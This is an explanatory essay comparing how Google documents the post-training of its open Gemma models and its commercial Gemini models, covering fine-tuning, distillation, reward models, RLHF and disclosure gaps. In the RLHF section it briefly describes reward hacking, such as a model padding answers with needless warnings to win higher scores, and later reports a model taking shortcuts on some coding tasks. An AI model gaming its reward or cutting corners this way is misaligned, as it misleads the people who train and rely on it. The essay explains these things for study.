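# What the Gemma reports reveal about Google's post-training, compared with the Gemini reports

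## Gemma, Gemini and the steps of post-training

Gemma and Gemini are two families of large language models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Gemini is the commercial family. People use it in Google's products, and software companies pay to send it requests. Gemma models are much smaller, and anyone can download and run them. Google has presented Gemma as an offshoot of its Gemini research since Gemma's first release, and it publishes accounts of how it trained both families, though in varying detail.

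Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, six trillion tokens for the larger of the first two Gemma models. The resulting model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the model into an assistant. It largely determines what the model will answer, what it will refuse and how much it hedges, so it is the stage that matters most to people who study alignment, or whether a system behaves as its makers and users intend.

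### Open weights and API access

Google announced Gemini in December 2023. *Gemini* (2023), the first technical report on the family, described three sizes: Ultra for the hardest tasks, Pro for general use and Nano for phones. It gave parameter counts only for Nano, which came in versions of 1.8 and 3.25 billion. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Google also post-trained the family in two variants, one for its own chat service and one for outside developers. "Gemini" therefore referred to more than one post-trained model even in its first generation, which matters when asking what Gemma might stand in for.

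Developers use Gemini through an API (application programming interface), which sends a program's text to Google's servers and returns the model's text. The weights stay with Google. For Gemini 4 Neon, which Google began rolling out on 18 November 2026, developers pay $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million tokens received, according to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026). They can choose among four levels of "thinking", or how long the model reasons before it answers, but they cannot inspect the model's internal workings. Google also decides how long each model stays available, and it has discontinued the general-purpose Gemini models from 1.0 through 2.5, so nobody outside the company can rerun old experiments on them.

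Google publishes Gemma's weights, unlike Gemini's, on public sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle. Anyone who downloads them has a copy that keeps working whatever Google does next, and can run the model offline, record its internal computations at every layer, or train it further. Until 2026, Google released Gemma under its own, more restrictive licence. Gemma 4 was the first generation under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use, as The Decoder reported. Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that Gemma had passed one billion downloads.

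Each Gemma generation comes in a pre-trained version and an instruction-tuned version, which is the same model after post-training. *Gemma* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on the first generation, explains that releasing both lets researchers investigate what current instruction tuning does to a model. This is an advantage over an API, because researchers can give the same prompt to the model before and after post-training and compare the responses. But the comparison shows only the total effect of post-training. The download includes no training examples and no record of which step caused which change, so outsiders depend on Google's reports for that information.

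### The releases side by side

The table sets each Gemma release beside the Gemini models that were current at the time. "B" stands for billions of parameters.

| Gemma release | Date | Sizes | Gemini models current at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21 February 2024 | 2B, 7B | 1.0 Ultra; 1.5 Pro, six days old |
| Gemma 1.1 | probably April 2024 | 2B, 7B | 1.5 Pro |
| Gemma 2 | 27 June 2024; 2B on 31 July | 2B, 9B, 27B | 1.5 Pro, 1.5 Flash |
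| Gemma 3 | 12 March 2025 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 2.0 Flash, 2.0 Pro |
| Gemma 4 | 2 April 2026; 12B on 3 June | E2B, E4B, 12B, 26B, 31B | 3.1 Pro; from 19 May also 3.5 Flash |

Gemma 1.1 has the least certain release date. Google's *Gemma releases* (2024) lists updates on 5 and 9 April 2024, and 1.1 most likely belongs to the first. The human comparisons in the main text of *Gemma* are for 1.1, while the figures for 1.0, released in February, are in an appendix. For Gemma 3, TechTarget gives 10 March 2025, two days before the date on Google's own announcement.

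The size labels are imprecise too. The first "7B" model has about 8.5 billion parameters, including the embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers. In Gemma 4, the "E" stands for "effective". *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives E2B 5 billion parameters in total, of which the team counts 2.3 billion as effective, and E4B 8 billion, with 4.5 billion effective. The 26B model is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token, in this case 3.8 billion parameters. The 12B model came out two months after the others, and *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presents it as a model for laptops. There is no comparable list for Gemini, because Google published first-generation parameter counts only for Nano.

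Release dates alone don't show which Gemini model, if any, helped to train which Gemma, so the models in the last column are not necessarily the ones used in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, came out thirteen days after Gemma 3, so work on the two must have overlapped. Google's launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, ties the Gemma 4 models to Gemini 3, while the technical report credits the Gemini 2.5 generation with the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. These statements can both be true because they concern different parts of the work, but neither identifies the source of the post-training.

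Google has since released a new generation of Gemini. It opened Gemini 4 Carbon, the most powerful of the Gemini 4 models, to developers and consumers on 10 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), and the faster Hydrogen and Neon followed within eight days. Among Google's open models, Gemma 4 was still the base for new work in December, when Google released MedGemma 2, a medical model that Mint's *Google introduces MedGemma 2* (2026) describes as a Gemma 4 derivative.

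### One prompt through the pipeline

Post-training recipes differ between companies and models. Developers may repeat steps, run them in parallel, or average the weights of several finished models. Still, most recipes share a basic structure, and the one the Gemma Team describes for its first generation follows it closely enough to serve as a detailed example.

Suppose a user asks, "Can I use bleach and vinegar together on my shower?" The right answer is no, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas. A model that has only been pre-trained might well respond with more questions about showers, because one question often follows another on web pages.

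Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example responses to a large collection of prompts. If the prompt asks about mixing cleaning products, for example, the response might say that the gas is poisonous and recommend using one product and rinsing it off well. Training adjusts the model's weights to make that response to that prompt more likely. The examples may be written by people or by another model. For Gemma 1, the team used a mixture of human-written and synthetic examples, all in English. They removed synthetic examples that contained personal information or toxic output, duplicated others, or showed a model misidentifying itself. To choose between possible mixtures, the team had a test model and a baseline model answer the same prompts, shuffled the answers, and had a larger model choose between them.

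Distillation trains a student model to match a stronger teacher model's outputs, or its probabilities for the next token. The probabilities carry more information than the finished text. After the words "the mixture gives off", a teacher might assign 60% to "chlorine", 25% to "toxic" and the rest to other words. The student can learn from all of these probabilities, whereas a written demonstration would show it only one word. Developers can use distillation in both pre-training and post-training. The Gemini Team used it in the first Gemini generation to train Nano from larger Gemini models.

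Demonstrations contain only good answers, so they don't teach the model to tell better answers from worse ones. After SFT, the model can still answer the shower question in many ways, some better than others. The developers therefore sample two responses. One explains about the gas and suggests using a single product, and the other declines to discuss hazardous chemicals. A rater picks the first. The two responses and the rater's choice make one item of preference data. For Gemma 1 the raters were people, who can usually compare two answers faster than they can write a model answer.

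The next step needs more responses scored than any team of raters could manage, so a reward model, trained on preference data, scores them instead. It might give the helpful answer 2.1 and the refusal −0.4. The scale is arbitrary, so only the gap between scores is meaningful. The reward model can score answers that no person has read, but it extrapolates those scores from the comparisons in its training data.

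The model that has been through SFT, now called the policy, writes new answers. The reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Repeating this over many prompts to train the policy to earn high scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Unlike in SFT, the policy learns from its own attempts, so it can find answers that score well without being good. For instance, it might add a page of warnings to its answer to the shower question because raters happened to like caution. Researchers call this reward hacking. The Gemma Team tried to limit it by having a large model, separate from the reward model, compare the policy's answers with those of a baseline. For some prompts, developers can partly avoid the problem with a verifiable reward, computed by running the code that the model wrote or by comparing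 its result with the known solution of a mathematical problem, but they can't check the tone of an answer about bleach this way.

The last step is a safety check. Testers ask a harmful question about the same subject, such as how to fill a closed room with the gas. The model should refuse that and still answer the question about the shower, so testers have to count both harmful answers and unjustified refusals. Google's policies for Gemma 4 prohibit, among other things, instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm, and the team reports few violations and a low rate of unjustified refusals. It ran these tests without safety filters, so the results reflect only train-time mitigations, meaning safety measures built into the weights by training. In practice, developers respond to a failed check by returning to an earlier step with new demonstrations or comparisons.

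### Drawing conclusions about Gemini from Gemma

Outsiders can learn quite a lot about what post-training did to Gemma, because its weights are open. They can compare the models from before and after post-training, search the network for the computation that leads to a refusal, or retrain the model and see which behaviors persist. With Gemini, they can only ask questions and read the answers. Even a refusal is ambiguous through an API, because it may come from the weights or from a separate filter that Google runs. It is therefore natural to study Gemma and draw conclusions about Gemini.

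Google's own descriptions give some reason to draw conclusions about Gemini from Gemma. At launch, Google described the Gemma 4 models as "built from the same world-class research and technology as Gemini 3". The Next Web (2026) reported that the two smallest are also the foundation for Gemini Nano 4, Google's next model for Android phones. A finding about E2B, one of those two, may therefore bear quite directly on Gemini Nano 4, though it has no such direct connection to Carbon.

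"The same research and technology" could mean that Gemma and Gemini used the same examples, reward models and order of steps, or only that two teams chose differently from a common set of methods. The 2024 Gemma report has signs of both. The Gemma Team trained its reward model "similarly to Gemini", but fine-tuned on English text alone, while Gemini was multilingual and handled images, audio and video.

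There are thus two questions: how much Google discloses about each family's post-training, and how far what people learn about Gemma, from the reports or the weights, applies to Gemini. Even a complete recipe for Gemma would reveal little about Gemini if Google had tuned the two separately. If Google had used the same recipe for both but described it in only a paragraph, that description would be of limited use to outsiders. In the first Gemma report, the team wrote that it had used a "novel reinforcement learning algorithm" for the policy update, but did not name the algorithm or say whether Gemini's developers had used it too.

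## What kinds of document Google publishes about each family

Google describes Gemma mainly in technical reports and recent Gemini models mainly in model cards. A technical report reads like a research paper and covers architecture, training and evaluation, with references. A model card is a short standard document on a model's data, uses, evaluations and limits. Every Gemma generation also has a card, and Google wrote technical reports on Gemini 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5. But outsiders who want to know how Google trained Gemini 3 and 4 have little besides the cards.

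### One technical report per family, until Gemini 3

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) opens with a promise to publish one detailed technical report for each model family, with the next to follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. Google published that report in summer 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), from November, opens with nearly the same paragraph but omits the sentence about technical reports. The card refers readers to a separate safety report and mentions no technical report on Gemini 3. Its citations for research on model architecture link to the 2.5 report.

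The Gemma Team's citations follow the same pattern. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* came out in July 2026, eight months after Gemini 3 Pro, but the latest Gemini report it cites is the one for 2.5. This may explain why the team credits the tokenizer to Gemini 2.5, while Google's launch announcement ties Gemma 4 to Gemini 3. If there was no Gemini 3 report to cite, the team would have cited the previous one, even for a component that both generations share.

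Google also publishes other documents about Gemini 3. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) assesses the model for severe risks in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research and harmful manipulation. It also includes an exploratory assessment of misalignment. The report covers what the model can do and how dangerous that is, so it is a poor source on how the model was trained. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page listed a report of this type only for Gemini 3 Pro.

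The other addition is a summary of training content, which the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish on a standard form. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family is dated 2 July, and its summary of the same title (2026) for Gemma 4 is dated 31 July. Because the headings are the same, these forms allow the most direct comparison of the two families in Google's own words.

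Many of the answers are the same too, so the comparison reveals less than one would hope. For both families, Google describes the post-training data as "different types of instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data, and human-preference data". That description would fit almost any modern assistant, so its use for both is weak evidence that Google trained the two families alike. It does confirm that Gemma 4's post-training used both reinforcement learning and human preferences, which readers of the technical report have to infer.

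### The post-training sections of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4

The reports on the two latest Gemma generations each have a section on "instruction tuning", their name for post-training. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) came out in the same month as the models. Its section has six paragraphs and about 280 words, not counting citations. Nearly half explain which special tokens developers must put at the start and end of a text, and another 60 or so cover how training examples were filtered and chosen. Two paragraphs, about 80 words in total, describe the post-training methods.

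In those 80 words, the team names distillation from a large instruction-tuned teacher, followed by reinforcement learning with BOND, WARM and WARP, three methods that Google researchers had already published. It lists human feedback, code execution and the correct answers to mathematical problems as sources of reward. It also cites nine papers, so a reader can look up how each technique works in its published form. But the team writes that it used "improved versions" of distillation and the three methods without explaining the improvements, so someone who faithfully implemented the published papers would still not have Gemma 3's procedure.

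The Gemma 4 technical report came out three months after the first models, and its section on post-training is shorter, with three paragraphs, about 180 words and no citations. About 80 of those words are again about special tokens, and the paragraph on data filtering is identical to the one in the Gemma 3 report. In the remaining two sentences, which total 36 words, the Gemma Team writes that it used "a similar post-training approach as in Gemma 3" and that Gemma 4 has a thinking mode, in which the model writes out a reasoning trace before it answers. The section does not mention distillation, reward models or reinforcement learning.

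"Similar" here could mean that the team ran the Gemma 3 procedure again with a newer teacher and new data, or that it kept the overall order of steps and replaced half the methods. That word is the only support for a claim that Gemma 4 went through WARP, for example.

The thinking mode is the larger gap, because Gemma 4 differs so much from Gemma 3 on tasks that need reasoning. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, the 31B model scored 89.2% and Gemma 3 27B scored 20.8%. Their competitive programming ratings were 2150 and 110. Better pre-training may account for part of this, but developers usually teach a model to reason at length in post-training, either by rewarding correct answers or by having it imitate a stronger model's reasoning. These methods shape how a model thinks in quite different ways, so anyone who studies whether reasoning traces are honest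 would want to know which one the team used, but the report has no information on this.

Google also discloses less about Gemma's pre-training than it used to, and in this respect the Gemma report now resembles the documentation for the closed models. For Gemma 3, Google gave the number of training tokens for each size, from 2 trillion for the 1B model to 14 trillion for the 27B. For Gemma 4, it gives the number of chips (10,240 for the 31B model) but no token counts. It describes the data as "a large-scale, diverse collection" from many domains and modalities, which is almost exactly the phrase in the Gemini 3 Pro card.

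Google disclosed more about Gemma after the first report, then less with Gemma 4. The first report does not name its reinforcement learning algorithm. The Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 reports name methods, and the report on Gemma 4, the most capable generation, mostly refers back to them.

### From the first Gemini report to the Gemini 4 cards

The current version of the first Gemini report has a long section on post-training, which may be the longest account for either family. Google has revised the report since the original version of December 2023, which may have lacked that section. Google also revised the first Gemma report to include Gemma 1.1. To know what Google disclosed at a given time, a reader needs the version from that time.

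The Gemini 2.5 report is a full technical report that briefly describes architecture, training and serving, then covers the models' performance and safety evaluations. Its passage on post-training is short and general, and names fewer methods than the 80 words on post-training in the Gemma 3 report.

Google DeepMind says that the Gemini 3 Pro card contains more essential information than earlier cards. Two sentences in the eight-page card, totaling 34 words, describe post-training directly. The first, which Google later copied into its EU forms, covers instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and human-preference data. The second adds that Google used reinforcement learning techniques that can draw on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, on a version of 2.5 that reasons for longer, had already mentioned theorem-proving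 data and called the techniques "novel".

A list of safety measures near the end of the Gemini 3 Pro card adds two more steps, supervised fine-tuning and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback". A critic is a prompted model that grades responses against written criteria. The quoted phrase may be the most informative in the card for alignment researchers, because it means another model's judgements helped shape Gemini 3 Pro's behavior. Google doesn't say what the criteria are or how much of the feedback came from critics.

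Later cards in the family add very little to this. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the entries on architecture, training data and data processing all refer to the Gemini 3 Pro card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers readers to the card for 3.6 Flash, even though it credits the new model with "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation". Referring back is reasonable, since Google describes each of these models as based on an earlier one, and repeating the same facts in every card would help nobody. But the references from 3.1 Pro lead to only two sentences about post-training, while the reference from Gemma 4 to Gemma 3 leads to named methods and nine papers.

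Google still relies on model cards for Gemini 4. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of all the cards, lists Gemini 4 Argon, the first model of the generation, with the date 13 October 2026. An edition of the index whose latest entry is from 5 November has no entry for Carbon, which Google had announced on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). The index gives the date of each card's last update, which may be later than its first publication. Gemma 1's card, for example, is dated February 2025, a year after the model came out.

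Google released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks, and the fourth, Neon, replaced Argon, as Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* noted. A company releasing models at that pace would understandably prefer short cards to long reports. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* refers readers to a Neon card for details. In the announcement, Google writes that it trained Neon to finish long tasks "without cutting corners, fabricating results, or overstepping user boundaries". Google reports that Neon took shortcuts on 2.45% of tasks in one coding evaluation, but does not describe the demonstrations or rewards that produced this result.

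The table compares the main documents from Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 onward. The word counts are for the passages on post-training and leave out citations.

| Model | Documents | Timing | Space for post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Technical report, card | Report in the month of release | Six paragraphs, about 280 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Card, technical report | No card two weeks after release; report in summer 2025 | A short, general passage in the report |
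| Gemini 3 Pro | Eight-page card, safety report, EU summary | Card and safety report in the month of release | Two sentences, 34 words, plus a list of safety measures |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Card | February 2026 | Refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for training data |
| Gemma 4 | Card, technical report, EU summary | Card on the day of release; report three months later | Three paragraphs, about 180 words |

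### What someone would need to rebuild the recipe

The Gemma and Gemini reports name post-training methods, but none gives the details needed to repeat them. To repeat Gemma 3's post-training, a team would need the prompts and responses, or at least their number and the proportions in which Google mixed them. It would also need to know which model was the teacher, how large the reward models were, how many steps of reinforcement learning Google ran, and the settings for each stage, such as the learning rate. The Gemma 2 report comes closest on reward model size, describing the reward model as an order of magnitude larger than the policy, but it gives no parameter count. In the EU form for Gemma 4, Google comes close to identifying a teacher by naming the Gemini 3 family as a source of synthetic training data, but a model that writes training examples is not necessarily the teacher in distillation.

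These omissions look deliberate, because the same reports are precise about other things. The Gemma Team states that Gemma 3 learned from 256 of the teacher's token probabilities at each position in pre-training. It also gives the typical number of training steps, 5,000, for a minor final procedure that produces compressed versions of the models for smaller machines, but it gives no numbers for the reinforcement learning that shaped the assistant's behavior. Commercial secrecy is the obvious explanation, though Google doesn't offer one. The detailed parts are also the ones developers need to run or fine-tune the model, such as memory requirements and the conversation format.

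Olmo 3 is an example of complete disclosure. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released this family of language models in November 2025, the same month as Gemini 3 Pro. Along with the weights, it published the training data, the code and checkpoints from successive stages of training. The post-training data includes the examples for supervised fine-tuning, the preference pairs and the problems for reinforcement learning. The institute also names the models that generated its data. For instance, in the preference pairs for its reasoning model, the better response came from a large Qwen model and the worse one from a very small Qwen model.

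Suppose a researcher finds that a model hedges too much on medical questions. If the model is Olmo 3, she can search the fine-tuning data for hedged medical answers, remove them, rerun that stage from the published checkpoint and see whether the behavior changes. If it is Gemma, she knows from the reports that Google included data to encourage "hedging, and refusals" because this reduced false statements, but she doesn't know how much of the data this was, and she can't remove it. She can fine-tune the finished model to hedge less, but that would not show where the hedging came from.

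Olmo 3 sets a standard of openness that few commercial developers come near. By that standard, Gemma's post-training looks nearly as closed as Gemini's, although the Gemma reports identify the steps somewhat more clearly.

### Outside criticism and Google's replies

The best-known dispute over Google's documentation concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made available in late March 2025 without a model card. Two weeks later there was still none, and Fortune (2025) reported this as an apparent breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at international meetings. Google had agreed that its model reports should cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias, and adversarial testing results. It had also committed to a voluntary G7 code with a similar requirement. Google answered that the documentation was "forthcoming".

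The card that followed was six pages long. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called its information on safety evaluations "meager" and also objected to how late it was. A Google spokesperson said that any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a more detailed technical report would come with the final version of the model. Google kept that promise, but the critics' point about timing is still valid because people had been using the model for months by then.

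The commitments that Fortune quoted concern tests, risks and limitations, and Google could have met all of them on the first day without mentioning reward models or distillation. Neither side was arguing about training recipes, so this type of pressure may produce better safety reports but gives Google little reason to describe its post-training.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index does cover training. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models score companies on a long list of possible disclosures, and the center's *Google Transparency Report* contains Google's results from the December 2025 edition. One item covers the five largest sources of usage data, meaning data from a company's own products, that went into building the model. Google's entry for this item begins with the company's stock description of the pre-training dataset, and it received a score of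 0.

Google answered a small part of that question in its July 2026 EU summaries for both Gemma 4 and the Gemini 3 Pro family. It writes there that it trains AI models on data from users of its products, such as chats with Gemini Apps. It doesn't give amounts or say whether it used those chats in pre-training or post-training.

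## Two readings of Gemma: a proxy for Gemini or a separate derivative

Google's documents describe the post-training of Gemma and Gemini too briefly for an outsider to compare the two step by step. Anyone studying Gemma to learn how Google aligns Gemini therefore has to decide how far the findings carry over. On one reading, Gemma is a small, open Gemini, and findings about it apply to Gemini unless there is a reason to think otherwise. On the other, Gemma is a derivative that a separate team built from some of the same components and then tuned for its own purposes.

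Both readings are consistent with the documents, but each goes further than Google's own statements. Much research on Gemma doesn't depend on either reading. Researchers studying how a language model computes a refusal can use Gemma simply because its weights are available, and their findings will hold for at least one real model. They need the proxy reading only if they also claim that Gemini probably works the same way.

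### What "proxy" could mean

Anyone who calls Gemma a proxy for Gemini is making at least one of four claims. The first is that Google used the same methods for both, such as the same reinforcement learning algorithm at the same stage. The second is that the two families share data and reward models, and so learned from the same raters' judgements. The third is that the finished models behave alike. The fourth is that evidence about one model's risks is also evidence about the other's.

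Any of these can be true while the others are false. Suppose Google ran the same training code for both families, but Gemma's raters preferred short refusals and Gemini's preferred explanations. If a user asked about mixing bleach and vinegar, Gemma would decline to answer and Gemini would explain that the mixture releases toxic gas. A paper on the algorithm would correctly describe how both models were trained but would not help anyone predict this difference.

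Distillation can produce the opposite case, in which the two models behave alike despite being trained differently. If a Gemini model wrote Gemma's training answers, Gemma could pick up Gemini's tone and refusal habits even if Gemini's reward model never scored Gemma's answers. Experiments on Gemma might then predict Gemini's responses quite well. But readers of Gemma's recipe would learn only how Google copies that behavior into a smaller model, not why Gemini answers as it does.

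Because a model's risks depend on its capabilities as well as its training, evidence of safety carries over better from a more capable model to a less capable one than the reverse. In the Gemma 3 report, the Gemma Team ran a reduced set of evaluations on the heuristic that thoroughly evaluating a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones. This is reasonable, because if a large model can't help someone make a nerve agent, a smaller relative probably can't either. But a researcher who uses Gemma as a proxy for Gemini reasons from the small model to the large one, which the heuristic doesn't support. The team found that Gemma 3 knew little about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, but that is no reassurance about a larger Gemini model. A bad result is more useful, because if some kind of training makes a small model deceive its users, that is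 at least a reason to check the large one.

### The case for a proxy

Google's strongest statements linking Gemma to Gemini date from the first generation. The abstract of *Gemma* describes the models as "built from the research and technology used to create Gemini models". In its conclusion, *Gemma* says the models benefited from the Gemini program's "learnings" on code, data, architecture, instruction tuning, RLHF and evaluations. This list includes post-training, but "learnings" could mean anything from a complete dataset to a piece of advice.

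At least one of Gemma's post-training practices has a documented origin in Gemini. *Gemma* and *Gemma 2* (2024), the report on the second generation, both present the use of examples that encourage hedging and refusals as following Gemini. The reports on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 describe the same practice without mentioning Gemini. Anyone who studies why Gemma hedges is therefore studying a practice that Google probably also used on early Gemini models.

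The general statements vary a good deal after the first generation. The abstract and introduction of *Gemma 2* have no comparable phrase. For Gemma 3, the Gemma Team writes that it "codesigned" the models with the Gemini family, which suggests a closer relationship than before, in which choices in one project can affect the other. But the team does not explain which parts were codesigned. It may have meant the architecture, since the passage goes on to discuss model sizes and consumer hardware. The introduction of *Gemma 4 Technical Report* presents the models as building on earlier Gemma generations. The claim that Gemma 4 shares its research and technology with Gemini 3 comes from Google's launch announcement, and Google has an obvious interest in associating a free model with its best commercial one.

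*Gemma* also argues that responsible releases are "critical for improving the safety of frontier models", and that publishing the pre-trained versions will support research on transparency and interpretability. This comes close to endorsing the proxy reading, because lessons from a 7B model can make frontier models safer only if some of them also apply to larger models. However, the argument is about frontier models in general, and a lesson that holds for every large language model would hold for Gemini even if another company had made Gemma.

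The shared tokenizer is firmer evidence than any of these phrases. Gemma 1 used a subset of Gemini's tokenizer, Gemma 3 used that of Gemini 2.0, and Gemma 4 uses that of Gemini 2.5. Gemma 1 was trained mainly on English, but the embedding table for Gemini's multilingual vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens takes up about a fifth of the 2B model's parameters. The team said it used the tokenizer for compatibility.

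Compatibility matters particularly for distillation because a student model can easily match a teacher's next-token probabilities only if both models divide text into the same tokens. If the teacher treats "chlorine" as one token and the student splits it in two, the teacher's 60% probability for "chlorine" has no direct counterpart in the student. The shared tokenizer therefore makes it easy to distill a Gemini model into a Gemma model, but it doesn't show that Google did so, since a common tokenizer also lets two teams share datasets and software.

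### Who worked on what

The people who worked on Gemma's post-training are easier to identify than the data they used. The first Gemma report doesn't name its reinforcement learning algorithm, but *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) identifies the one used for Gemma 1.1 as J-BOND. J-BOND is a practical version of best-of-N distillation (BOND), which trains a policy to directly produce the kind of output that picking the best of N samples would give. The same researchers also used J-BOND for two Gemma offshoots, CodeGemma 1.1 and RecurrentGemma, the second of which has a different architecture that needs less memory for long texts.

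*RecurrentGemma* (Botev, De et al., 2024) lists the six members of its RLHF team by name. All six also co-wrote the BOND paper and the paper on WARP, which merges several policies trained by reinforcement learning. Four of them co-wrote the paper on WARM, which averages several reward models into one. Google credits all six in the reports on Gemma 1, 3 and 4.

| RLHF team member | Method papers | Gemma 1 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
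|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pier Giuseppe Sessa | BOND, WARP | Core contributor | Contributor | Core contributor |
| Robert Dadashi | BOND, WARM, WARP | Core contributor | Technical lead | Core contributor |
| Léonard Hussenot | BOND, WARM, WARP | Core contributor | Technical lead | Core contributor |
| Johan Ferret | BOND, WARM, WARP | Contributor | Core contributor | Core contributor |
| Sertan Girgin | BOND, WARP | Contributor | Contributor | Core contributor |
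| Olivier Bachem | BOND, WARM, WARP | Contributor | Technical advisor | Core contributor |

The overlap goes well beyond these six. The BOND paper has 20 authors, of whom 17 are credited on Gemma 3 and 15 on Gemma 4. Because the people who invented the methods also worked on the models, the published papers are probably a good guide to Gemma's post-training, even where the technical reports are brief. The continuity also makes it more likely that "similar" in the Gemma 4 report means the same people developed the Gemma 3 procedure further.

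The links to Gemini are weaker. The credits in *Gemma* and *RecurrentGemma* thank Gemini's model, safety, infrastructure and evaluation teams, which confirms that the projects were in contact but also suggests that they were separate. Some senior people have worked on both, such as Koray Kavukcuoglu, who announced Gemini 4 Carbon and appears in the credits for Gemma 1, 3 and 4. But two projects with the same executive sponsor don't necessarily use the same reward model. Names in the Gemini reports would also be weak evidence, because those reports credit very large teams for every kind of work.

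Sessa and colleagues mention Gemini as an example of a model trained in the usual stages, but do not connect it with J-BOND. Their list of models tuned with the algorithm covers only open models, so Gemini's absence is not evidence that Google used something else. If they had a method that beat the standard ones on Gemma, they would naturally offer it to the Gemini team. That is a plausible guess about how a company works, and the proxy reading relies on several such guesses.

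### The case for a separate derivative

*Gemma*, the first Gemma report, also contains some of the best evidence against the proxy reading. Its introduction describes the models' architectures, data and training recipes as "inspired by the Gemini model family". That wording would be odd if the team had simply reused Gemini's recipe. It fits better with a team that knew how Google had trained Gemini and made its own choices.

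Gemma 2, like Gemma 1 but unlike Gemini, used only English demonstrations and preference data. The team could still have taken these examples from Gemini's collection, but a shared reward model is less likely. A reward model trained only on English comparisons would be poor at judging answers in Hindi or descriptions of a photograph, so Google probably didn't use it for Gemini as a whole. This argument doesn't apply to Gemma 3, because the team extended its post-training to other languages and images.

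Each Gemma generation's post-training also builds on the previous one's. For Gemma 2, the team extended the post-training data from Gemma 1.1 and used a similar reinforcement learning algorithm. The team describes Gemma 3's approach as an improvement on its earlier recipe, and Gemma 4's as similar to Gemma 3's. This fits a product line with its own history. If Google had been adapting each new Gemini recipe for smaller models, the team would more naturally have compared its approach with the current Gemini's.

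The team also chose the final post-training data mixtures and training settings for Gemma 1 and 2 by testing them on Gemma, aiming for more helpfulness with less harm and fewer false statements. The mixture that works best for a 7B model may not be best for one many times larger, even if both teams start with the same pool of examples.

A model's size affects how often it should hedge. In the Gemma Team's comparison, Gemma 3 27B scored 89.0 on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 91.8. On SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions, Gemma scored 10.0 and Gemini 44.3. Gemma can reason through many problems almost as well as the larger model, but it knows far fewer facts, so it ought to admit ignorance much more often. Training that teaches one model to hedge appropriately could fail on the other, leaving Gemma overconfident or Gemini evasive. A competent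 team would probably adjust this part of the recipe, which alignment researchers care about, for each family.

For *Gemma 2*, Google pre-trained the 2B and 9B models by distillation but trained the 27B model from scratch. Since its methods differed even within one Gemma generation, there is little reason to assume that it trained Gemma and Gemini identically.

Finally, the two families face different risks after release. *Gemma* points out that a company serving a model through an API can filter its inputs and outputs. Gemma has no such layer of defense, and Google can't take the weights back, which gives Google a reason to build more caution into Gemma's weights than into Gemini's. Google also has a reason to build in less, since developers want an open model that they can adapt. The right amount of safety training for Gemini therefore isn't obviously right for Gemma.

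These arguments are strongest for Gemma 1 and 2, whose reports contain the most detail about data. They make a shared reward model unlikely in those generations, but are much weaker evidence against shared methods. For Gemma 3 and 4, the derivative reading depends more on general reasons to expect a small open model to need its own recipe.

### Where the readings disagree

The identity of the teacher matters most. If Gemini models taught Gemma in post-training, Gemma may have inherited their judgements about what to refuse and how to phrase refusals. *Gemma 2* describes its post-training teacher only as a larger model, and *Gemma 3* describes its own only as a large instruction-tuned model. *Gemma 2* also refers to a planned distillation "from 27B to 9B", which suggests that another Gemma was the teacher in pre-training, at least for the 9B model.

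The two readings also differ on whether Gemma and Gemini were trained with the same rewards. A shared reward model would pass on its flaws to both families, so if Gemma had learned to add needless warnings, Gemini probably would have too. If Google instead trained two separate reward models in a similar way, each could have its own flaws. Shared verifiable rewards would affect the models' character less, because the correct answer to a math problem is the same for everyone.

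Google averaged the weights of several models for Gemma 2 and used WARP, another weight-averaging method, for Gemma 3. It is unclear whether Google also does this with Gemini. If it doesn't, any behavior that averaging weakens or preserves in Gemma could be absent from Gemini or present to a different degree.

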